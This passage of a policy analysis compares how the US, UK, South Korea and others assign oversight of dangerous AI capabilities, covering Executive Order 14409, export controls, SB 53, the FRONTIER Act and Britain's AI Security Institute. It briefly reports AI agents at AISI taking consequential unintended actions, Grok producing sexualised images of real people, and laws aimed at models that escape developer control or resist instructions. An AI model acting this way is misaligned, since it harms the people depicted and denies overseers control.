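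The state acted quickly again on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, a November 2026 article in Fortune, reports that Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and that it then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports two recalls under the federal process that same month, although one had no fix yet.

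Waymo can object that its cars are safer than the drivers they replace. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. If that holds on freeways, the ban may put some passengers into more dangerous cars. But most of those miles were probably on slower streets, and an average is little help in judging the risk of a rare error at freeway speed near a road crew. The state's caution seems reasonable for a limited period.

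Federal and state oversight overlap usefully because each level learns about problems from different sources. Federal officials rely heavily on company reports and complaints from around the country, while the state has its own permit conditions and highway patrol. But both responded to problems that had already occurred on public roads. The state permit covers only driving. If a car's voice assistant gave a passenger instructions for making a weapon, neither level would have an obvious reason to examine it.

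### What California's privacy agency had to give up

California voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020 and told it to write rules on automated decisions, including people's right to opt out of them. The agency began formal rulemaking in November 2024 with a draft that also covered targeted advertising, the monitoring of workers and students, and the training of AI on personal data.

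Businesses objected to the cost of the rules, and politicians objected to both the cost and the agency's claim to authority. In February 2025 a group of Democratic state legislators wrote that voters had given the agency power over privacy, not a general power to regulate AI, and that AI policy belonged to the legislature and the governor. Governor Gavin Newsom warned in April that the rules could have unintended consequences and threaten California's lead in technology. Alastair Mactaggart, an agency board member who had helped write the state's privacy law, also thought the draft went too far.

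The board agreed to narrow the rules in May, approved them in July, and got final clearance in September. Businesses must comply with the parts on automated decisions from January 2027.

| | Draft, November 2024 | Final rules, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Those that replace or "substantially facilitate" a human decision | Those that replace or substantially replace one |
| Decisions covered | Jobs, housing, lending, education, health care, insurance, criminal justice, essential goods | The first five |
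| Targeted advertising | Right to opt out | Dropped from these rules |
| Monitoring of workers, students and public places | Notice and right to opt out | Risk assessment in some cases |
| Training AI on personal data | Notice and right to opt out, if the system was capable of certain uses, such as making deepfakes | Risk assessment, if the company intends certain uses |

The agency estimated that about 90% of the businesses covered by the draft's rules on automated decisions would no longer have to follow them. A company can now avoid those rules by having an employee make the final decision, provided the employee understands the tool's output, reviews it and has authority to overrule it.

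The legislators' objection about scope was reasonable, because targeted advertising is very different from deciding who gets a mortgage. The objection is weaker for training, which uses personal data on an enormous scale and so clearly falls within privacy law. The legislators also had unusual leverage over the agency, because the legislature's leaders share the power to appoint its board with the governor and the attorney general.

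This dispute counts somewhat against Wilson's view that agencies avoid tasks outside their core work. The privacy agency moved towards AI voluntarily, and other politicians with a claim to the subject pushed it back. The most important loss for capability risk is in the last row of the table. Under the draft, a system's capabilities could trigger the rules whatever its developer planned to do with it, whereas the final version depends on the developer's intentions. Even the draft would have led to notices, opt-outs and risk assessments about personal data, not to tests of whether a model could help with an attack.

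### The tool that wrote fake reviews

In one case, the FTC came close to treating a capability as an offence. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with many uses, one of which was generating detailed customer reviews from a few words of input. In 2024 the FTC charged Rytr with providing the means to deceive and with an unfair practice, because the reviews would contain invented details and some subscribers had generated thousands of them. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the feature. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that a tool does not become illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud.

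Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and that December the FTC cancelled the order. It concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. Its reasons are respectable, since people can also write fake reviews with a word processor. But the same legal problem is more dangerous when a model can write ransomware. If a developer isn't responsible for what customers might do with its product, the FTC needs to find a broken promise, misused data or an injury that the company itself caused before it can act.

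The Rytr decision does not permanently close this route. The statute has not changed, another commission could revive the theory, and the 2026 investigation may lead Ferguson's own FTC to a broader view of unfairness. Any case would still have to begin with a product or an incident. California's motor vehicle department can keep a car off the freeway until the company shows that it should be allowed there, but none of these agencies has a comparable power over the release of a general-purpose model. Federal vetting and newer state laws on frontier models take a different approach for that reason.

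## Who supervises the most capable models in the United States?

No federal statute assigns anyone to supervise the most capable models. During 2026 the White House, an intelligence agency, the Commerce Department, members of Congress and several states all tried to take on part of that role, using legal powers they already had or seeking new ones. Some of these powers bind developers, and others work only if developers agree.

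### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department acted first. In August 2024, its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards and cannot punish anyone, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not include every frontier developer.

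The testers work in a unit that Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick reshaped in 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center has no statute of its own, although a draft bill described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* would give it one. Until Congress passes such a law, a later secretary could close the center about as easily as Lutnick created it. CAISI has specialists, and it has access to a model when the developer cooperates. But it has no duty to test any particular model, and it can't order a developer to fix the problems it finds.

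### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this announcement triggered the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly in charge of frontier models. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks, while CISA helps defend civilian networks. The order gave the three agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure how well models can hack, and a voluntary framework for developers to share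 models with the government.

| Task | Who leads | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the tests and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The national cyber director, the president's science adviser, and Commerce through NIST |
| Set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director | The national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA and others in the Defense Department |
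| Run a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | The national cyber director, the NSA and CISA |

Commerce therefore has only a consultative role in designing the process, although it had held testing agreements since 2024. It is not among those the NSA's director must consult about the threshold, which in practice determines which models the framework covers.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. It can also help choose the "trusted partners" that will use the model before the public does, and give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners get it. The developer can also offer the government less time or no access.

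The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The legal journal Just Security argues that the order could not have done so, because it cites no statute that would support a permit system, and courts would quickly block a system without statutory support. The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

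The order's criteria are deliberately narrow and measure only hacking ability. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees this focus on hacking as part of a wider move from AI safety, the concern of a 2023 order that Trump revoked, to AI security.

### Three agencies in the lead

This division is easiest to criticize for separating experience from authority. CAISI's staff had tested frontier models but now had to advise other agencies, including the Treasury, which has no obvious expertise in testing them. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would do technical work such as building the benchmarks, and with what resources. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in 2027. Joint leadership also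 makes it easy for each agency to blame the other two if a dangerous model gets through.

But there is a good case for the choice if the danger is a cyberattack. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as part of its work, so it can probably judge a model's hacking ability better than a standards institute can. CISA works with the utilities and hospitals that would have to repair their systems, and the Treasury works with the banks. Developers would also find it harder to train a model to pass a classified test than a public one. The agencies would examine the model itself instead of relying on the company's account of it.

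The case is much weaker for other capability risks, because the NSA has no comparable advantage in biology or in judging whether a model would resist its developer's instructions. The agency also has a conflict of interest, since it may want to exploit a newly discovered security flaw before anyone fixes it. The order's design therefore makes more sense as a cybersecurity programme than as supervision of frontier models in general.

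### Commerce stops a model

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce used a much stronger power when it applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable. Its authority over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it stop companies from sharing sensitive technology with foreigners without a licence.

The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The Center for American Progress says it removed all public access to the models. Both descriptions can be right, because export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and an online service can't easily check every customer's citizenship. Switching the model off for everyone was probably the only quick way to obey.

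Unlike the June order, export controls are binding. Congress also exempted decisions under the 2018 act from most of the usual rules on public comment and court review, so Commerce can act quickly and companies have few ways to contest its decisions. Export controls suit the risks posed by a model's capabilities better than most of the older statutes do, because officials can act on what a model can do before anyone uses it to cause harm.

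But Congress wrote the export statute to keep technology away from foreign adversaries. The statute does not require Commerce to examine new models, and it gives Commerce no obvious reason to stop an American from using one to attack an American hospital. The controls also did not keep Anthropic's Fable line off the market permanently. Anthropic had released a newer version by November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

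The administration was already using another power against Anthropic. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. That power covers military purchasing rather than model capabilities. The Center for American Progress concedes that the June controls may have been legitimate, but argues that the administration's record of punishing opponents leaves little reason to trust it.

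### A request that is hard to refuse

On 26 June OpenAI previewed its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said the government had asked for this, and chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news". The Center for American Progress says Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The government appears to have used no legal power. Its request came two weeks after it had shown what it could do to one of OpenAI's competitors.

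Critics on the left and the right concluded that the order had become an involuntary approval system. A writer in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted this and declared the prediction correct. The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing". Axios had already described the administration's interventions in individual companies as a "shadow AI policy" without clear rules.

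The criticism is mostly right about June and July, when the government had a large say in when two companies' newest models reached the public. It is less convincing as a description of a lasting system, because two cases within a month don't establish one. A proper licensing system would also have been fairer to developers, because it would have published criteria, explained refusals and allowed appeals. Just Security predicted that courts would block compulsory approval, but a company that has agreed to a request has no order to challenge.

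### A brokers' regulator, a rejection and an accord

In July, press reports described a very different proposal, a body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Almost every firm that sells securities to the public has to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The SEC approves most of the rules and hears appeals.

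A voluntary version of FINRA for AI would need only the companies' consent, but it would lack the compulsory membership that makes FINRA effective. Federal law requires brokers to belong, so a broker that FINRA expels generally can't stay in business. No law requires frontier developers to join a similar body. The SEC could examine whether an AI company had misled investors about a model's dangers, but not whether the model was too dangerous to release. Congress would have to make membership compulsory and give a regulator the power to make that judgment.

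President Trump rejected new controls on AI in September. Another executive order and an industry accord followed on 29 September. Neither can fill the legal gap, because an order can't replace a missing statute and an accord depends on the companies' promises. The accord's main legal force may come from the FTC, which could treat a broken safety promise as deception.

### Rules that only some companies have seen

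The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the start of August, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). They did not publish it. The White House discussed it with top technology companies on 4 August. The next day, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework exempts cheaper models that anyone can download.

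Whether that exemption is dangerous depends on where the framework sets its threshold. Most downloadable models are weaker than the best commercial ones, so exempting them may do little harm. But a developer can't recall a model once thousands of people have copies, so testing before release matters more for downloadable models than for any other kind.

*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the process were confidential. In September a coalition from the left and the right demanded publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds a commercial objection, that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, while most open-source developers had not seen them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) includes the NSA's leading role in the concern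 about secrecy.

The government has a reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret, because they could show attackers which techniques work. That argument doesn't justify hiding the procedure, because officials could publish who reviews a model, how long the review takes and how a company can object without revealing any test questions. On 13 October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic things outsiders did not know, such as which models the framework covered and whether a company in the programme could still share its models with foreign governments.

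### What the states require

The states have passed the only American laws written specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments, by the time they release the model.

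SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. This definition is much broader than the hacking tests in the federal order.

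Two California offices share supervision of the most capable models. The Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires, receives reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Large developers must also send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but neither office can order a developer to withhold a model.

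New York's attorney general and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will enforce the state's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The department has experience inspecting companies and charging them for it, but it will have to hire people who understand AI models.

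Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, adds outside audits. This addresses a weakness in California's approach, which depends heavily on what developers report about themselves.

These laws are binding, but they let developers decide most of what their safety frameworks require. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. California's governor vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the state may now be moving back towards that approach. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that recommendations released on 18 November call for the state to set minimum standards itself, and lists California among the places where proposals would allow emergency shutdowns.

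### What officials could do in December 2026

Suppose in December 2026 a large developer in San Francisco finishes a model that can break into hospital networks and guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. The developer plans to sell the model to the public in January.

The NSA could test the hacking ability if the developer offered access, but the federal order gives it no role in testing for the virus. CAISI could examine both dangers if the developer agreed. California would require a report on the model, and its attorney general could seek a penalty if the company released the model against its own safety framework. If the framework allowed the release, selling the model would not breach the company's duty to follow it. The FTC could act if the company misled customers about its safeguards.

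Only Commerce could plausibly keep the model off the market, with export controls like those it used in June. It would have to justify the controls by citing the danger of foreigners getting the technology, even if officials were mainly worried about American users. If the developer let only its own staff use the model, none of these bodies would clearly have the power to stop it, although California would still expect a summary of the risks.

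| Arrangement | Who acts | Legal force | Risks covered | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | CAISI, in Commerce | Voluntary | Whatever the developer agrees to let it test | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Hacking ability | No |
| Export controls | Commerce | Binding | Foreign access to sensitive technology | In effect, yes |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general and emergency office | Binding | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by models, loss of control | No |
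| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general and financial regulator | Binding from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | No |

### Which enforcer would Congress choose?

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The main proposals on frontier models differ on who should enforce them.

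| Proposal | Enforcer | Strongest power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A new office in Commerce, with the attorney general and states seeking fines | Suspension of development, release or internal use |
| SAFE AI Act outline | The sponsors' announcement names none | Emergency authority to stop a dangerous model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Shutdown orders in certain emergencies |
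| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | No release unless the developer takes part in federal testing |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft in June that would have made CAISI the main recipient of incident reports and let it license outside auditors. By July they had moved those duties to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, and a November revision kept them in a Commerce Department office.

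As the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains, the July version applies to the same 10^26 operations as SB 53 and adds duties as companies get bigger. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the under secretary. Its assessors could see unredacted records at any time. If they concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, the case would move quickly:

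1. The assessors refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model for up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. To renew it, the secretary has to make a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

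A company that ignored an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. This would give Commerce a clear power to stop a dangerous model, even one that its developer uses only in-house. No American regulator has that power now.

The bill has weak points. Assessors would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweighed it, so a very useful model could pass while still posing substantial danger. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing. The blog post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July text creates the under secretary's position in a single line of the definitions, although the official would have 180 days to write several sets of rules. If the office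 had too few staff, it would not meet one of the conditions for supervision, even with strong powers.

The argument for having the Energy Department supervise the most capable models is its expertise. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons, run some of the world's fastest computers and employ people with security clearances. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill, introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme at the department and require developers of the most powerful systems to take part. Those that released a system without doing so would be fined at least $1 million a day. The programme would look for loss of control as well as misuse by adversaries. The department has little experience of regulating software companies, but for this task its weapons scientists may learn to regulate more easily than existing regulators could learn about weapons.

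Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Bureau of AI objects that officials may not know what evidence should trigger such emergency powers or whether the shutdown procedure works. Regular testing before an emergency would help with both problems.

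The FRONTIER Act would also settle some of the dispute between federal agencies over jurisdiction, because its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of an imminent catastrophe. That might prevent a repeat of June, when a company lost access to its market under a statute written for exports. But an administration could still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

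The proposals differ just as sharply on the states' role. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. According to its summary, the clause targets laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, so it is unclear whether a bar on "new" duties would leave existing ones in force. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, call their plan "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under that approach, states could keep their own enforcers as a second check. Republicans are also split, and Representative Chip Roy has called overriding state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

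Freeman and Rossi's account of how Congress divides power seems to apply here, since committees tend to favour the agencies they oversee. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to both its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). The Science Committee also had its own text, which would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department, under the official responsible for standards (House Science Committee, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released an AI safety framework that looks to a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Congress had enacted none of these proposals by the end of November.

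## What happens where a country relies on existing regulators or names one coordinator?

While the US Congress considered which agency should enforce a law on frontier models, the British government tried to do without such a law. Since 2023 it has asked existing regulators to apply a common set of principles to AI. It has also set up an institute that tests the most capable models but has no legal power over the companies that make them.

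### Five principles and no statute

The policy dates from *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) under a Conservative government. SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper* (2024) lists its five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Each regulator would interpret them within its own remit. Ministers worried that a statute would hold back innovation and soon be out of date. They expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to take account of the principles later, but never did.

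Giving regulators principles for AI does not extend their jurisdiction. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a phone company whether the AI in its network is robust because it already regulates phone companies, but it can't ask the same of a company that sells a model to accountants. The UK government expected some gaps and planned a central function to "coordinate, oversee, and evaluate" the framework (*AI regulation*, 2023). Its civil servants could tell ministers about a gap but could not regulate the activities that fell into it.

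In February 2024 the UK government confirmed that existing regulators would enforce the principles without new legislation, as Data Protection Report's *UK Government's response to AI White Paper consultation* (2024) explains. It conceded that "binding requirements" would eventually be necessary but, according to a legal briefing co-written by Oli Jones, would legislate only when "confident that it's the right thing to do".

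### What the regulators said they lacked

The government asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April 2024. Few asked for new powers. The key regulators had also told a parliamentary committee that they were "well-placed" to handle AI in their sectors, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Where regulators did report a shortage, it was usually a specific one:

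- The Equality and Human Rights Commission lacked money. Its budget had stayed at about £17 million for years while prices rose, which limited how much AI work it could take on.
- The medicines regulator had rules that let the makers of many AI medical tools certify their own products. It planned to move many of these tools into classes that need outside approval.
- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to go to court to enforce consumer law. A statute passed in May 2024 let it decide such cases and impose fines itself.

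Ofcom was much better staffed, with about 60 AI specialists. The government had announced £10 million for the rest, which would come to less than £1 million each if split equally among a dozen regulators. The Commons science committee judged this "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge", Wired-Gov reported.

No regulator offered in its plan to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. That fits the prediction that agencies avoid costly technical work outside their own field, but it is weak evidence, because the government had asked each regulator only about its own remit. Thirteen regulators could each truthfully say that their powers are adequate for their own field, such as banking, without those powers being adequate for AI as a whole. The government had promised its own analysis of the gaps, which the committee welcomed, but an election intervened that July.

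### A forum with four members

Britain's best-known attempt to coordinate its regulators is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The Competition and Markets Authority, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, set it up in July 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021.

The forum has no statutory powers, so it can't investigate or fine a company or overrule a member. The four regulators pay for a small central team and contribute their own staff to joint projects. In 2024 the government added £2 million for a one-year pilot, the AI and Digital Hub, which gave companies a single informal answer to questions that involved several regulators. A firm whose chatbot used bank records to suggest investments, for example, would otherwise have had to ask the data protection and financial regulators separately.

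Much of the forum's other work is research and agreed positions. In 2022 it published papers on the harms of algorithms and on how to audit them, and in 2025 it asked companies what regulatory problems they faced with AI agents. The data protection regulator has also issued a joint statement with the CMA on how privacy and competition interact, and another with Ofcom on protecting users' privacy while keeping them safe online.

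This probably prevents some disputes like the one between Italy's competition and communications authorities, though that is hard to prove because disputes that officials settle in a meeting leave little record. In 2021 a House of Lords committee thought the forum was too weak. It recommended a basis in statute, an independent chair, and the power to direct members when they disagreed, but the government left the arrangement voluntary. In 2026 *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concluded that many regulators deal with some AI harms but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". That is a harsh judgement of a forum created to coordinate, but a fair one, since the equality, medicines and workplace safety regulators are not members.

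The forum, like the EU's duty to cooperate, gives its members no new powers, so none of them gains authority over a model's capabilities.

### Ofcom and the two versions of Grok

Ofcom reached the limit of its jurisdiction in January 2026. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act 2023. The act lets Ofcom fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and, in serious cases, ask a court to block a service.

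But Grok was also available as a separate app and website, and Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. The act regulates services on which users encounter each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. Other users can see an image that Grok makes and posts on X, but an image that someone makes alone in the Grok app is not shared with other users, and a tool that only generates an image isn't searching the web. Ofcom could still consider whether xAI had broken the rules that require pornography services to check ages, but those rules don't address whether the tool should produce such images at all.

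The model and the harm to the woman in the photograph were the same in both places, and only the way of obtaining the image differed. As with the gene-edited mushroom that escaped review in the United States, the test for whether the law applied was based on an older way of doing things.

The overlap helped here, because the data protection regulator could reach conduct that the first regulator could not. An image of an identifiable person is personal data wherever someone makes it, and the data protection regulator opened its own investigation of X and xAI in February. That month the government also promised to extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, which shows how quickly ministers will move to close a gap when the victims are visible. The extension would not have closed the gap for capability risk, since those duties concern illegal material that reaches users.

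### The legal status of the AI Security Institute

Britain's expertise on capability risk is in the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a research organisation inside a government department and was not created by statute, so ministers can change its work or close it without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they renamed it and moved its focus towards security and crime.

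The institute has more than 100 technical staff, according to the AI minister's October statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). Few governments have anything comparable. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but notes that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on the developers' goodwill.

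Keeping that goodwill now takes diplomacy. Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to keep the institute's access to models before release. The effort succeeded, and AISI scientists were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But a British minister had to negotiate, partly with another government, for access that a regulator could normally demand.

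The institute clearly meets only one of the four conditions for supervision: it has staff who can judge the risk. Developers give it access voluntarily, no law requires it to look, and it can't order a correction. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that "AISI is not a regulator". The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access or the disclosure of incidents. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees.

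According to *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), AISI was among the organisations whose AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. AISI's incident occurred in 2026, after it had deliberately given its agents internet access. It stopped the work, investigated itself, published the results and tightened its controls. AISI deserves credit for this response, but Britain had no mandatory reporting of AI incidents, so disclosure was largely voluntary. A private laboratory might choose not to disclose a similar incident in order to protect its share price.

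### The AI bill that has not arrived

Labour came to power in July 2024 with a plan to legislate on AI. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme, it promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, according to Deniston, Edwards and Bond's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, published that day. No bill followed, and the speech of May 2026 did not mention one, according to DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). The government addressed AI in other bills instead, including one that would let companies test new products in controlled environments and another on police use of facial recognition.

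Pressure for a dedicated law grew during the autumn. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator. It objected that developers could pass liability on to the businesses using their systems, even though those businesses are often less powerful and less able to find a fault. The Business committee was more concerned with frontier models. It listed ten gaps, including no legal powers to obtain a model, no safety evidence before release, no controls on models that developers use internally, and no power to stop a deployment.

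"We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Ministers had in mind the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, which requires providers of essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, to manage cyber threats. The government said it would consider strengthening the regime to cover near-miss reporting and autonomous systems that evade human control.

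On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with secondary legislation to follow. In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets it much more broadly, as allowing the government to inspect AI companies and test their products anywhere in the world. If Smith is right, Britain would gain its first legal power to inspect a frontier developer. The government would not have to use that power, however, and much would depend on the secondary legislation.

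The government's statements in December suggest that ministers did not intend general supervision of frontier models. They wanted international agreement first, through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a domestic law on frontier AI and compulsory testing before release. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law. Days earlier, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

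Reynolds's main argument was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, adds that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. These concerns deserve to be taken seriously because most leading developers are American or Chinese, the British market is small compared with the American one, and AISI can learn far more from a cooperative company than from one that sends only what its lawyers approve.

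The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. American developers still sell in the EU under the AI Office's supervision, which offers some support for his view. But the EU is a much larger market, so a company might accept rules there that it would refuse in Britain. If AISI does keep its access only as long as nobody can act on its findings, it may discover a serious danger in time but be unable to do more than tell the developer.

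Britain has no body with residual authority, meaning a legal duty to handle whatever other regulators do not cover, so nobody is legally responsible for a danger that belongs to no sector. AISI studies such dangers, the National Cyber Security Centre publishes advice, and an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reports to the prime minister.

### Countries that chose a coordinator

South Korea and Brazil have dealt with residual authority more directly. India considered a new authority and ended up closer to Britain.

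| Country | Main coordinator | Who is responsible for a danger outside every sector |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ministers, with a voluntary forum of four regulators | Nobody by law |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | The ministry, mainly for models above a computing threshold |
| Brazil, under the Senate's bill | Data protection authority | The data protection authority |
| India | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Nobody by law |

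South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and put the Ministry of Science and ICT in charge. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI in listed fields such as energy, health care, hiring and lending. Separate duties apply to very large systems, whatever their use. These systems must reach a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, the same figure as California's, and meet further criteria on how advanced and risky they are. The company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry.

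The ministry can demand documents, inspect a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, which makes South Korea's answer the clearest of the four, at least on paper. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry must also promote the AI industry, which may make it slow to order a Korean company to stop. Neither set of duties would cover a dangerous model that needed less computing and that nobody used in a listed field.

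Other Korean regulators kept their own statutes, so naming a lead ministry has not ended overlap. In February 2025, before the act applied, DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea after the privacy commission raised concerns about how it handled data. The lead ministry can now supervise the largest models without first finding a privacy breach.

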